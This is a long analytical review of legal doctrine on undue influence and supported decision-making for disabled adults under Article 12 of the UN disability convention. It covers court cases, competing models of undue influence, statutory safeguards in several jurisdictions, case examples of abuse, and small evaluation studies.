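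The trial judge found that the mother's influence on the patient was real but had not "sapped her will and destroyed her volition". The Court of Appeal thought there was ample evidence that the influence was undue. Lord Donaldson said it did not matter how strong the persuasion was, as long as the patient still decided independently. He said a court should ask whether she really meant what she said or was "merely saying it for a quiet life" or to satisfy someone else. He thought influence was stronger when the patient was in pain, tired or depressed, when she and the persuader had a close relationship, such as parent and child, and when the persuader used certain kinds of argument, particularly religious ones.

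Craigie notes that the mother presumably acted in good faith. She probably believed she was protecting her daughter from sin. But if the daughter did not share that belief and was too ill to resist it, her refusal was no more her own than if her mother had acted from malice.

Courts have been more reluctant to find undue influence in other medical settings. A fertility clinic with ethical concerns about using sperm after a man's death asked a patient to withdraw his consent to this, and he did. After he died suddenly, his widow, known as Mrs U, argued that the clinic had exerted undue influence. She lost. The Court of Appeal said that judges should be slow to find undue influence because consent is so important in the law on fertility treatment. It also noted that nobody's life depended on the decision.

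### Undue influence as a lack of mental capacity

Lord Donaldson treated Miss T's mental capacity and her mother's influence as separate questions, but Bodey (2010) combined them in *A Local Authority v Mrs A*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Contraception, capacity and coercion* (2010) describes Mrs A as a 29-year-old woman with serious learning difficulties. The authorities had removed her two earlier children at birth. She later married a man who also had a learning disability, and stopped using contraception. The local authority asked the court to declare that she lacked the capacity to decide about contraception and that requiring her to use it would be in her interests.

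The judge held that Mrs A could not weigh the advantages and drawbacks of contraception, as the Mental Capacity Act's test requires, because her husband had put her under "coercive pressure". He classified her overborne will as a mental incapacity. But Solicitors Journal's *Judge slams local authority for "social engineering"* reports that he could not see how using force on her would be acceptable.

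Classifying the problem this way may help a court examine which abilities the pressure has damaged. In the case of the man whose mother said they were of one opinion, an expert testified that he could not weigh the decision because he could not imagine being separate from her. The court avoided ruling on that theory by finding that his brain injury left him unable to decide.

The main objection is that this model treats what one person does to another as a defect in the victim's mind. Mrs A's husband applied the pressure, but the judge found that she lacked capacity. The act also requires an impairment, so a woman without one whose husband bullied her in the same way would still have capacity under it. The Committee already rejects mental incapacity as a reason for taking decisions away from people, and using the concept to protect them from their supporters would bring that reason back.

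### The vulnerable adult

Some people pass the capacity test in the Mental Capacity Act despite being under heavy influence. The High Court can protect them through its inherent jurisdiction, a power to protect people whom no statute covers. Craigie describes two cases about elderly parents living with their sons. In *Re L*, there were reports that the son had threatened and controlled his parents. The Court of Appeal said the power extends to a vulnerable adult whose will has been "sapped and overborne" by someone's improper influence. It added that very little pressure may be enough when it works through affection, duty, religion or family obligation.

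Mr Meyers's case is harder because there was no evidence that his son had forced him into anything. Mr Meyers wanted to live with his son and had the mental capacity to make that decision. The judge nevertheless found that the son's influence was "insidious and pervasive" and "malign in its effect if not its intention", and that the intensity of the relationship prevented Mr Meyers from making rational and informed decisions.

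Craigie calls this the will and vulnerability model. The legal scholar Lucy Series has suggested that it may suit supported decision-making, but nobody has clearly defined vulnerability. Judges have resisted doing so, and Michael Dunn and colleagues found that judges often equate it with having a disability or a mental illness. Having a disability does not automatically make most people easier to influence. Craigie argues that a court applying the ordinary test of an overborne will can already consider that someone is frail, exhausted or devoted to his son. Also calling him vulnerable adds little and risks discrimination.

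Meyers's case also shows how a court examining influence can end up judging whether the decision was wise. Many parents live with difficult children out of love, guilt and a sense of duty. The judge called these motives "confused and distorted" in Mr Meyers's case. If the reason was the harm he suffered, the court was close to the outcome approach, which judges a person's ability to decide by what they choose.

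### Discursive control

Craigie begins her proposal with the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act. The act requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before concluding that the person cannot. The code tells helpers not to use "undue pressure", which it says might include "seeking to influence the person's decision". Taken literally, that wording could forbid almost any support.

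She narrows it by adapting an account of free decision-making by Philip Pettit, who also developed the idea of non-domination. Influence is undue if it limits the person's ability to respond to the features the options already had, or limits the person and supporter's discussion of those features. Daniel's sister may tell him what the rent would do to his savings and ask how the move fits with his wish to see more of his friends. She may not offer him a holiday for staying at home or threaten to stop visiting if he leaves, because either would add a new reason unrelated to the room. Aggression is undue because it tends to end the discussion.

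This explains what is wrong with threats without requiring a harmful decision, a bad motive or a diagnosis. The proposal is new, so Craigie can't cite a ruling that applies it, but it would improve the inquiry in a case like Mr Meyers's. A court could find out whether he was able to talk to his son, or anyone else, about living elsewhere, instead of judging whether his love for his son was distorted.

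Craigie worries most that courts would cancel decisions too readily. She suggests that even saying "If I were you", when nobody has asked for advice, might narrow the discussion enough to count as undue influence. On that view, Daniel's sister may have gone too far just by telling him that she would rather he stayed with their parents. It is also unclear which features an option already has. If Daniel's sister says that she will miss him, she is reporting a real consequence of the move, but she is also appealing to his affection for her, and Craigie lists emotional leverage among the things a supporter may not introduce.

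### Whether supporters should stay neutral

Disability organisations disagree about persuasion as much as judges do. Scope, in Victoria, Australia, tells support workers not to influence a person towards a decision because it fits the workers' own beliefs or is what they would choose themselves. It says workers who cannot avoid influencing the person should find someone else to support that decision. People First, an advocacy organisation in Scotland, says good support "will challenge the individual" but never take away the right to decide. It considers influence undue when it makes someone act differently from how they would of their own free will.

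Craigie gives a good reason to doubt that supporters should always be neutral. Someone who asks a friend for help with a decision about a loan or contraception usually wants more than clear information and a promise to respect whatever she decides. If the friend offered nothing else, most people would think he had let her down. A rule that supporters must not challenge people with disabilities would deny them help that others expect.

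Scope's advice makes more sense for the support workers it addresses, who may know the person only slightly, may have been assigned by an agency, and may have an interest in whichever choice makes the shift easier. A sister whom Daniel has chosen and has disagreed with for years can challenge him with less risk. Mindy Chen-Wishart, whose work Craigie discusses, argues more generally that influence becomes undue when it breaks the norms of a particular relationship. In a society that values deference to parents, for instance, a court is less likely to cancel an adult child's guarantee of a parent's debts. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide what people may expect of a supporter before they could say when a supporter's influence is undue.

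The dispute is also easier to resolve if rules about supporters' behaviour are separate from rules about which decisions a court may cancel. A service could tell its workers to stay neutral and retrain or replace one who keeps giving opinions. But a worker saying she liked the flat does not by itself mean that a court should cancel the person's tenancy.

Well-meant pressure still needs a limit. Suppose a father nags his son every evening until he agrees to put most of his wages into a savings account. The father is honest and gains nothing, and the account is a good one. Bingham and colleagues say that undue influence can occur without any disadvantage to the person, but will seldom become an issue in such cases. Chen-Wishart goes further and regards unfairness in the transaction as essential. Yet if the son agreed only to get some peace, he was pressured rather than persuaded, and Article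 12 was meant to end this sort of paternalism.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether the father must have done something wrong for his influence to be undue. Bingham and colleagues say that undue influence means somebody has misused their influence. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argue that it can be innocent, because it depends on the quality of the other person's consent. Their critics find it insulting to call someone's consent impaired when that person acted knowingly and intentionally. In supported decision-making, Birks and Chin's view has a practical advantage. Relatives who mean well are probably a more common problem than crooks, and a son may be more willing to challenge a decision if he does not have to accuse his father of abuse.

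### The tattoos under the six models

The young woman in Scotland would get different answers depending on which model a court used.

| Model | What would have to be settled | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modes of influence | Whether anyone threatened, deceived or manipulated her | Undue, if the group said it would drop her |
| Overborne will | Whether she came to want the tattoos or gave in | Uncertain, because wanting to keep one's friends is an ordinary motive |
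| Inference from the situation | Whether she trusted or depended on the group or the artist, and whether the purchase calls for an explanation | Probably undue if she did, unless the artist can explain why she bought so much |
| Overborne will as mental incapacity | Whether her disability and the pressure left her unable to weigh the decision | Uncertain, and a finding against her would let others decide in her best interests |
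| Overborne will with vulnerability | Whether she is a vulnerable adult whose will the group has overborne | Uncertain, with a risk that her disability would count as proof |
| Discursive control | Whether the group added reasons unrelated to the tattoos or closed off discussion | Undue, because losing her friends has nothing to do with the tattoos themselves |

The threat matters most under modes of influence and discursive control. Without it, she would be a young woman spending too much to look like her friends, as many people her age do. Even without the threat, the presumption would still apply if she relied on the group or the artist, because the bill was large and the artist profited. A court could then cancel the contract without deciding exactly what the group had said to her.

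Of the six, Craigie considers three potentially suitable for supported decision-making: the overborne will, inference from the situation, and discursive control. All three have drawbacks. The overborne-will test lets supporters put a lot of pressure on people, inference from the situation makes harm central, and discursive control could undo too many decisions. They could also be used for different purposes. Discursive control would make a good rule for training supporters, inference from the situation would suit transactions from which a supporter gains, and a court could require proof of an overborne will before cancelling any other decision.

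These doctrines cannot reverse a physical change such as a tattoo. *Article 12 CRPD* points out that they mostly cancel legal acts that have already happened and offer little help in designing safeguards to prevent them. They also usually depend on the person going to court. If she does not believe anyone is influencing her, she will not go, and someone else has to act without her consent.

### When the person wants to stay

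Kong (2015), in *The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and Article 12*, argues that respect for a person's will and preferences protects them poorly against undue influence. She imagines P, a woman with learning and cognitive impairments who lives with her father. He forbids her to see her social workers, punishes her if she answers the door or the telephone, and repeatedly tells her that she could not survive without him. The few times social workers reach her, she says she would love to return to college and go on outings. But when asked about living elsewhere, she says she wants to stay with her father because she is "completely helpless without him".

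Kong understands the Committee to hold that P's wish to stay is binding if every offer of support fails. Bach and Kerzner would let officials investigate serious harm and arrange help, but they too would ultimately let P refuse that help. Kong finds this inconsistent, because advocates of Article 12 want the state to support people inside their private relationships, yet treat those relationships as off limits when they become abusive. Feminists have long argued that when the law stays out of the home, it protects whoever has power there. An English judge has likewise held that the right to family life is not a "trump card" for a parent, and that the state may have a duty to intervene to protect an adult child.

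Kong's other argument uses relational autonomy. P's father has spent years destroying her trust in herself, so deferring to a wish he produced may serve his control more than her autonomy. Kong concludes that removing P from her father could be justified if it would help her become more autonomous in the long run, provided that P takes part in the discussion, even if the decision goes against her.

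Kong expects the objection that this treats disabled people worse than other adults, who are free to stay with abusive partners. She replies that impairments can make some people easier to exploit, and that taking this into account is not discriminatory. By the objectors' logic, she says, intervening when a woman chooses to stay with a violent man would also be discriminatory.

*Article 12 CRPD* offers the best reply to Kong, although it does not address her directly. Once officials may set aside what someone says because it is not her authentic wish, they are again judging the inner workings of her mind. The chapter warns that this offers "significant potential for new bases for coercion". A psychiatrist could say that a patient's refusal of medication came from years of bad company, and a local authority could say the same about a woman's choice of an unsuitable boyfriend. The chapter also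 acknowledges that the Committee requires protection against undue influence to respect the person's will, even though undue influence makes her will uncertain.

In Kong's example, P's father isolates her, punishes her and frightens her with stories about her helplessness. This conduct meets even the Committee's narrow definition, so the example does not show that the Committee would fail to recognise abuse. But the Committee does not clearly explain what to do next if P refuses to leave. P has said she wants to go to college and on outings, and her father is stopping her. Part of the answer is to make him let her go, which would carry out her wishes without requiring anyone to decide that her wish to live with him is inauthentic. The comparison with violent men also supports this approach, since the state can act against a violent husband without taking away his wife's power to decide where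 she lives.

If P still wanted to go home after several months at college, her wish would be much better evidence of what she wanted, and the case for removing her would be weaker. She would have had other company and some experience of managing without her father, and she could express her wish to someone he had not chosen. But her father has obstructed every attempt at mediation, so she will not get those months unless somebody has the power to make him let her out.

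## Safeguards in legislation and what they cost

P's father turns away the social workers who come to see her, so someone with legal powers needs to reach her. In New South Wales, Australia, she could go to the Ageing and Disability Commission, a public body that investigates the abuse of disabled adults and older people. According to the commission's *Inquiry into supported decision-making in NSW* (2026), its staff usually need the adult's consent before they investigate. They can start without it if reasonable attempts to reach the adult have failed, or if the allegation or the danger is serious enough. If the adult refuses, staff keep working with her on the problem, and she can change her mind later.

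An investigation begins only after somebody reports a concern, but Article 12(4) of the Convention requires states to build in protection from the start. Paragraph 29 of General Comment No. 1 adds conditions. National laws turn these requirements into rules about who may be a supporter, how an agreement begins and ends, and who checks on it.

### The requirements of Article 12(4)

Article 12(4) covers every measure that relates to the exercise of legal capacity. States must have safeguards to ensure that such measures:

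- respect the person's rights, will and preferences;
- involve no conflict of interest or undue influence;
- fit the person's circumstances and go no further than necessary;
- last for as short a time as possible;
- come up regularly for review by a competent and impartial body that is independent of those involved.

The safeguards must also be proportionate to how much a measure affects the person's rights and interests. A state would breach this rule if it supervised a woman's grocery shopping as closely as the sale of her house.

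Respect for a person's will and preferences is hard to turn into a procedure because a reviewer has to know what the person wanted, but written records help. Inclusion Ireland's *The role of family and supporters in supporting decision-making*, a guide to Irish law, describes Jane, who does not speak and may be moving into a house with three people from her day centre. Her family told the staff that she seemed uncomfortable with one of them. The staff had not noticed this, but over several weeks they saw her turn away and go quiet whenever that person came in, and they recorded it. A reviewer could compare their notes with what the family said.

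An Australian royal commission proposed that people's "will and preferences" should direct decisions about their lives. In its letter *Inquiry into Supported Decision-Making for adults with Disability and Older people* (2026), People with Disability Australia (PWDA) objects that this shortens the Convention's phrase, "rights, will and preferences", and wants "rights" included. The word matters for someone like P, whose stated wish to stay at home conflicts with her right to be free from abuse.

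A strict ban on conflicts of interest would disqualify many of the people whom disabled adults trust most. A mother who lives with her son may depend on his share of the rent, and a sister may know she will have to take her brother in if a move goes badly. British Columbia and Ireland therefore exclude people who work in the adult's care home, but make exceptions for close relatives. Texas has a narrower rule for supporters who will also be paid to provide services, which lets the adult name an alternate supporter just for planning those services and keep the usual one for everything else.

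A case from New South Wales shows what can happen when people treat any conflict of interest as a reason to remove a supporter. Tom lives in supported accommodation and had a support coordinator to arrange his disability services. When the coordinator began working with Tom's accommodation provider, his mother decided this was a conflict of interest and replaced the coordinator. Tom had said he wanted to keep the coordinator, and he had barely seen his mother for years. An official visitor complained that nobody seemed to have considered managing the conflict in a way that respected his wishes.

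Many statutes guard against undue influence through formalities at signing. The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Est. Code Section 1357.055* (2015) requires the adult and the supporter to sign voluntarily in front of a notary or two witnesses aged at least fourteen. Such a witness can confirm that the adult signed, but not what the supporter said to the adult beforehand. Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 goes further by requiring the notary to interview the adult separately before anyone signs a support agreement and check that the document matches what the adult wants.

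The rules on proportionality and duration are easiest to apply to powers that a court imposes. Joe, a young man with an intellectual disability in New South Wales, was receiving no services because his mother, who controlled his disability funding, saw no point in them. When Commission staff met him without his mother and used pictures to ask about going out, he nodded and smiled broadly. After trying for a long time to persuade his mother, the Commission obtained a short guardianship order that let his brother make decisions only about access to services. Joe still chose his own activities and said which support workers he preferred. The Committee would call this substitute decision-making, but the order was narrow and temporary.

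It is less obvious why support should be brief when someone has chosen it, since he may want it for life. Colombia limits support agreements to five years, after which the adult has to make a new one. If Daniel lived there, he and his sister would have to visit a notary every few years. That is a modest burden, and it would give him a regular chance to leave her out of the agreement.

### Leaving a supporter, or challenging one

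In paragraph 29 of General Comment No. 1, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that people must be able to end support at any time. Third parties must be able to verify who the supporter is and to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. Nobody may use a person's need for support as a reason to limit other rights, such as voting, marrying or consenting to treatment.

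Some statutes make it harder to end a supported decision-making arrangement than it would be without a formal agreement. In *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, law professor Nina Kohn (2021) notes that an adult in Alaska must end the agreement in front of two witnesses or have the termination notarised, and must then notify the supporter in one of the ways the law allows. Indiana, Louisiana and Rhode Island require a written revocation. These rules create a clear record, but someone who cannot write or get to a notary may be unable to comply. A statute could let the adult end the agreement by any clear sign, and also protect a bank that had not yet heard that the agreement had ended.

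Colombia restricts the right to refuse support in another way. An adult whose support agreement covers a type of transaction must use the agreed support for it, or a court may annul the transaction. Under the law, the adult need not follow the supporter's advice. But if a man's agreement named his brother as his supporter for selling his car, he would have to end or change the agreement before selling it without consulting his brother.

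A legal right to leave also does little for someone with nowhere to go. Simon, a man in his forties with a progressive neurological disorder, lived with his friend Michael in New South Wales. Michael had cancelled Simon's speech therapy, taken away his communication technology, and attended every appointment. One service believed Simon could not speak, because he never spoke in front of Michael. Neighbours heard slapping, and somebody made an anonymous report. Once Simon was alone with staff he trusted, he told them he did not want to go back. Michael had told him that the only alternative was a nursing home. The Commission and other services helped Simon move into his own accommodation, and his health improved considerably.

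The way outsiders can raise concerns about a supporter differs from one law to another. In British Columbia, anyone with grounds for concern can raise an objection with the Public Guardian and Trustee, a public official. Ireland's Decision Support Service, the agency that oversees the 2015 act, investigates complaints about supporters. In Texas, people who know about an agreement must report suspected abuse, neglect or exploitation by the supporter. The Texas duty is narrower than what paragraph 29 requires, because it doesn't cover a supporter who treats a person kindly but ignores what they want.

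Compulsory reporting also reduces the adult's privacy. Kohn objects that it prevents people with agreements from speaking in confidence to a doctor, lawyer or priest. Indiana's duty to report applies even when the suspected abuser is not the supporter, so a woman who signs an agreement about her bank account may lose the chance to talk privately about abuse by her boyfriend. The New South Wales practice of asking for consent first gives the adult more say over what happens next.

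### Four laws compared

The table compares one arrangement from each of four laws. Ireland's 2015 act, which came into force in 2023, also provides for a decision-making assistant, who only helps the adult decide, and a court-appointed representative, who makes certain decisions for the adult.

| | British Columbia: representation agreement | Ireland: co-decision-making agreement | Texas: supported decision-making agreement | Colombia: support agreement |
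|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper's role | Helps the adult decide, or decides for them | Makes specified decisions jointly with the adult | Helps the adult understand and communicate | Helps the adult understand and communicate, and represents them only if expressly authorised |
| How it starts | In writing, with witnesses | In writing, followed by registration | In writing, before a notary or two witnesses | Before a notary or conciliator, who first sees the adult separately |
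| Who may not serve | Paid carers and care-home staff, except close relatives | Care-home staff, except close relatives, and people with certain convictions | No general exclusions | Anyone in litigation with the adult or with a conflict of interest |
| Continuing checks | A monitor for routine finances, with exceptions such as a spouse | Annual reports to the Decision Support Service | No routine checks | Expires after five years at most |
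| How the adult ends it | By written notice | In writing, with notice to the Decision Support Service | By terminating it at any time | Before a notary or conciliator, at any time |

Texas gives the helper the least power and checks on them the least. British Columbia gives the helper much more power, so it has more reason to require a monitor. The adult names the monitor, often someone they know, who can visit them and ask to see the accounts. A visit from this monitor is less alarming than an official inspection, but a monitor who is an old friend of the helper may not check carefully. Ireland uses a public agency with a panel of visitors. The agency's staff have no such loyalty to the helper, but they may never have met the adult.

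British Columbia's act also prohibits making a representation agreement mandatory. This guards against the risk that, once formal agreements exist, a care home or bank will start refusing to deal with anyone who lacks one.

### What banks, doctors and courts must do

Someone else, such as a bank, usually has to act on a supported decision. Ireland keeps a searchable register where a bank can look up a co-decision-maker and see what the agreement covers. Agreements with decision-making assistants are not on the register, so these assistants have to show a paper copy. Registration makes it harder to keep using an agreement that has ended, but it also creates an official record of who needs help with decisions, and some people would prefer to keep that private.

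Other organisations may not recognise a supporter's formal status. In the Australian state of Victoria, a tribunal can appoint a "supportive guardian", who helps an adult make decisions without taking them over. PWDA says that few people use this option, partly because nobody outside the tribunal recognises it. As a result, some adults have to accept full guardianship just to deal with one agency.

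Under the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Est. Code Section 1357.101* (2015), anyone who receives a supported decision-making agreement "shall rely on" it. The section protects them from liability for what they do in good faith and in reliance on the agreement.

The Committee also requires doctors to consult the disabled person directly and to try to make sure that a supporter neither decides for the person nor has undue influence over them. In practice, a doctor who lets a supporter into the room should find time to see the patient alone as well.

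Courts are starting to adapt too. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can appoint a "litigation supporter", and must consider what the person wants in doing so. PWDA says some Australian courts are looking for ways to use supporters instead of litigation guardians, who run a case on someone's behalf, partly because suitable guardians are hard to find. In Texas, Zaffirini's *S.B. No. 66* proposed changing the law on what an agreement lets a supporter do in legal proceedings.

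### Whether US laws help supporters more than disabled people

By March 2021, ten US states and the District of Columbia had passed laws recognising supported decision-making agreements. Kohn reviewed the laws and concluded that they did little for disabled adults and exposed them to new risks.

Kohn starts from the fact that nobody needs a statute to ask for help. The law professor Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, has never had a formal plan, but she consults her husband and closest friends about major decisions. A state that forbade this would probably violate constitutional protections for free speech and association. In most of the states Kohn reviewed, the only new right adults gained was to have their supporters keep their information confidential. Texas went further by making the supporter a fiduciary, who must act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest.

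Supporters gained more, because Alaska, Delaware and Nevada let them enforce an adult's decision without the adult taking part. Kohn imagines a man who quarrels with a friend and tells his supporter he no longer wants to see the friend. The supporter has never liked the friend, so she blocks his number and tells him not to visit. Most people would make up after a few days, but this man may not know that his friend has been trying to reach him. A supporter could also keep raising a question until she got the answer she wanted, and then never mention it again.

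The statutes also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. North Dakota protects supporters who act in good faith from claims of ordinary negligence, and most of the laws protect third parties who rely on an agreement. Kohn compares these agreements to a durable power of attorney, which lets one person act for another and is so widely abused that critics call it a "license to steal". Someone granting a power of attorney must at least have mental capacity, and the person receiving it has fiduciary duties. Most supported decision-making statutes require neither. They also lack the training, minimum standards and independent checks that reformers spent decades adding to guardianship.

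Advocates give several reasons for the laws. The American Civil Liberties Union, which Kohn quotes, says that a formal agreement would let doctors, bankers and lawyers accept a disabled person's decision without fearing a lawsuit. Supported Decision-Making New York, a project that promotes such agreements, describes the legislation as a protection against discrimination. Some advocates opposed giving supporters fiduciary duties because they thought fewer people would agree to take on the role.

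The ACLU's argument addresses a real problem. If a bank will not take a woman's instructions, she gains little from knowing that she always had the right to ask her sister for help. Kohn replies that protecting the bank from liability takes away a legal claim the woman would otherwise have had. That is true, but she may prefer an account she can use today to the chance of suing if something goes wrong. Which matters more depends on how often banks refuse such customers and how often supporters cheat them, and we cannot learn either from the wording of the statutes.

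Kohn also argues that third parties have a reason to ignore their suspicions, which is too strong for some of the laws. North Dakota makes an exception when someone has cause to believe that the supporter is abusing or exploiting the adult, and the District of Columbia has a similar one. Texas protects only people who act in good faith, and a bank clerk who thought a supporter was lying might find that hard to show. But Texas also requires the clerk to rely on the agreement and makes no exception for suspicion. A clearer rule would protect the clerk if she followed an instruction she had confirmed with the customer, but not if she relied only on the supporter's word.

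Kohn would prefer to bar courts from removing an adult's right to make decisions that the adult can make with support, and to have the state expand access to that support. *NSW Parliamentary Inquiry into Supported Decision Making 2026* (2026), from the Council for Intellectual Disability in New South Wales, similarly proposes that a tribunal should need evidence that supported decision-making had been exhausted before it could appoint a guardian. Such a rule would protect disabled adults from guardianship, but it would not make banks more willing to deal with them. It would also require more public spending, and Kohn thinks the existing laws appealed to fiscal conservatives partly because they reduced it.

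### Control that looks like support

New South Wales has not yet passed a law on supported decision-making, although its law reform commission recommended one in 2018. The *Inquiry into supported decision-making* by the NSW Parliament Committee on Ageing and Disability covers barriers to using supported decision-making and ways to limit substitute decision-making. The inquiry was still collecting evidence in August 2026, the date of the Mental Health Coordinating Council's *Supplementary Questions* (2026).

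The Ageing and Disability Commission told the inquiry that it had received 24,753 reports of abuse, neglect and exploitation between January 2020 and December 2025. They included 4,763 allegations of financial exploitation, 1,750 of misuse of a power of attorney and 460 of misuse of guardianship. These are allegations, not findings, and they do not measure how many arrangements work well, but they support Kohn's view that legal authority can become a means of abuse.

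Amy's case shows that an abuser may not need legal authority. She has a brain injury that makes telephone calls difficult, and her husband had a long history of violence towards her. He refused a wheelchair and a hoist, which left her stuck in bed, and he did not allow her a mobile phone. He also turned down disability services on her behalf, with no legal power to do so. He was careful to present each refusal as her wish, telling services that Amy found wheelchairs uncomfortable or preferred her family's help. The Commission says that if it had not visited her, it might have mistaken this for a working supported decision-making arrangement.

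Police checks and annual reports would not have helped Amy, because her husband never had to register in any formal role. Services accepted his word because it was quicker than talking to her. When staff met her in private and gave her time, she could weigh her options and say clearly what she wanted. The disability insurance agency then noted on her file that it would take instructions only from her.

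A private conversation is also a fairly gentle safeguard, because it takes no power from the adult and does not require anyone to assume that the supporter has done something wrong. But it takes time, and Amy needed several visits to a regional area. It can also fail if the adult is too frightened to speak.

Delay can itself be dangerous. Joan, a woman in her eighties with dementia, could no longer communicate intentionally. Her husband allowed one hour of paid care a week and limited her food so much that people described her as starving. Only one support worker reported this to the Commission, which applied urgently to the tribunal. Joan's son became her guardian, and she was able to stay at home with proper care.

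### The right to take risks

*Supported decision-making for adults with disability and older people in NSW* (Hall, 2026), written for the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, proposes much stricter supervision. The state's Ageing and Disability Commissioner would register supporters, set requirements such as national police checks, monitor supporters' conduct and publish reports. These measures could keep out some people with a record of exploiting others, and would give officials a chance to notice a pattern of complaints.

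They could also leave people with fewer supporters. Daniel's friend from work was happy to look at a room with him, but might have refused if he first had to pass a police check, join a register and accept a monitor. Daniel would then have gone alone or stayed at home. Other adults take friends to see flats without anyone checking the friends' criminal records. The Committee says that systems of support should not "over-regulate the lives of persons with disabilities", and that protection from abuse must be on an equal basis with others.

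Supervision can also affect the decisions themselves. The Committee says that protection against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". Even if the law requires this, a monitor has a reason to discourage risks. If he lets a woman lend her savings to an unreliable friend and the money disappears, people will ask why he did nothing, whereas nobody is likely to complain if he talks her out of a holiday she could have afforded.

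June, another of Inclusion Ireland's examples, lives in her own flat and wants to manage her money without help from friends or family. She sometimes struggles with her budget, and her brother says he should take over the account, which worries her. She took a short course on household budgeting and felt much better. A monitor who saw only her bank statements might have sided with her brother. To avoid this, a statute could direct monitors to examine the supporter's conduct, such as whether he explained the options or stood to gain, and let the adult judge whether the decision is wise.

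Some staff in Ireland have misunderstood the new law in a way that makes ordinary help harder to get. In a guide, Inclusion Ireland reports that they sometimes think respecting a person's will means excluding the family, or that relatives need a formal arrangement before they can take part. It describes a man of twenty-eight whose service moved him to a new house and day programme to "increase independence", without inviting his sister to the meetings. He became withdrawn and anxious. When staff finally spoke to his sister, she explained that he needed gradual preparation for change and was strongly attached to particular people. The guide does not measure how common such mistakes are. Inclusion Ireland advises that most people need no formal arrangement and that nothing has to change if informal support is working.

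Ireland's law increases supervision with the supporter's legal power. A brother who talks things over needs no paperwork, while a decision-making assistant needs an agreement but does not go on the register. Michael, who inherited €40,000, registered an agreement to decide jointly with his sister how to invest it, and continued to handle his everyday spending himself. This is a sensible way to meet Article 12(4)'s requirement for proportionate safeguards, but legal power is an imperfect guide to danger. Amy's husband would have received the least supervision under Irish law. PWDA warns that undue influence can be hard to spot in informal relationships, but adds that having a trusted network is far better than having none.

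It would therefore make sense to add checks for particular warning signs, whatever the supporter's legal status. A bank could speak to a customer alone before she transfers her house to the nephew who helps her, and a doctor could speak to a patient alone if her husband answers every question for her. Neither would need to question the woman's decisions about rent or friends, or ask her supporter for a police check.

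Practical help can sometimes make a tribunal order unnecessary. Kelvin, a First Nations man with multiple disabilities, was living with his mother and siblings in emergency accommodation and had no access to his own money. Somebody had applied to the tribunal for orders over his affairs. The Commission asked for an adjournment, met the family several times, and helped sort out the identity documents he needed for a bank account. It also told his mother that she was expected to explore and follow his wishes. She remained his supporter, he began learning to manage his own money, and the case never reached a hearing. The Commission says demand for its work is growing and it would need more money to take on a larger role.

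## What studies of supported decision-making have found

Laws on supported decision-making are based on two assumptions: that people will make more of their own decisions with help, and that agreements, monitors and complaints procedures will restrain supporters who take over. Researchers have barely begun to test either one. Most studies are small, rely on interviews and describe people who are happy with their support, but the same interviews contain many examples of supporters steering people's choices, sometimes deliberately. Studies have measured undue influence only by asking people for their impressions, and there is almost no evidence on whether safeguards change how supporters behave.

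### What the pilots measured

*Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) reviewed pilots that ran in Colombia, Peru and Argentina between 2015 and 2019. The projects worked with 23 adults in Bogotá, 20 in Lima and 16 in Mar del Plata, about half with intellectual disabilities and half with psychosocial disabilities. All the projects used forms of person-centred planning, in which a person sets out their goals and the people around them work out how to help. In Bogotá, each participant spent five sessions of about two and a half hours on planning and recorded their dreams and preferences in a booklet.

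The evaluators relied on interviews and observation. In Bogotá, some participants began to speak up and families changed how they helped. In Lima, people with intellectual disabilities reported more autonomy but struggled to reach their goals because they lacked effective support. Some of their chosen supporters did little, which left most of the work to a parent or another main carer. Participants with psychosocial disabilities attended less often and most valued meeting one another, which they described as therapeutic.

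These results show little about legal capacity. The Colombian report did not cover decisions with legal consequences, and participants in Lima made few of them. Many participants in Argentina discussed treatment, sexuality, property and living independently, but there is no description of how their supporters worked. The projects in Colombia and Peru also checked whether people reached their goals but not how they had chosen them, so they would have counted it as a success if a mother picked her son's goals and helped him reach them.

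*Supported Decision Making Pilot* (Pell and Mulkern, 2016) gives much more detail about a project in western Massachusetts, run by a disability rights law firm and a service provider. Nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities signed agreements naming between two and ten supporters each. The evaluators interviewed all nine, fifteen of their supporters, four care managers from the service provider and four of the law firm's staff. They listed 72 decisions made with support by July 2016, including 19 about health and 15 about money. One woman chose to have foot surgery after getting a second opinion, and another person considered buying a gun to protect loved ones.

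More recent projects have been larger and have involved other groups. In *I Want to Be Interdependent*, Hyseni, Martinis and colleagues (2026) recruited 31 adults with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder in New York and California. They helped participants write support plans and interviewed them up to four times in 2019 and 2020, and 22 completed all four sessions.

Minnesota paid five organisations to promote supported decision-making. According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025), they gave direct services to 567 people between July 2024 and September 2025, and 81 people joined a supported decision-making programme. They also helped 71 people to set up a less restrictive alternative to guardianship, regain some rights under a guardianship or end one. The 71 include both people who left guardianship and people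 who may never have been under it.

None of these six projects is known to have had a comparison group. In Minnesota, for example, some of the 71 people might have kept or regained their rights without the programme.

### Changes in who decides

The clearest legal change in Massachusetts was that a court ended one man's guardianship. His parents, who had been his guardians, became his supporters along with his sister. Thirteen of the fifteen supporters Pell and Mulkern interviewed thought supported decision-making had made a positive difference, mostly to people's confidence and willingness to speak up. One of the nine adults said it felt better because "my parents aren't so in charge of me anymore".

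Better evidence comes from three decisions that other people thought unwise. One person accepted a lift from friends who had been drinking, another refused glasses, and a third stayed at a day programme whose manager had wrongly called them a troublemaker. In each case the person's preference prevailed, which suggests their will was decisive in Groll's sense. But these were only three of 72 decisions, and we cannot tell whether supporters rarely disagreed or usually got their way before a disagreement became visible.

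Control over money barely changed. Before and after the pilot, all nine adults had a representative payee, someone who receives and manages a person's Social Security benefits. The number with a bank account in their name alone stayed at three. One supporter said her family had used supported decision-making all along and that the pilot had only given it a name. For two of the nine, care managers could not separate the effects of supported decision-making from those of shared living, in which a disabled person lives in a provider's home.

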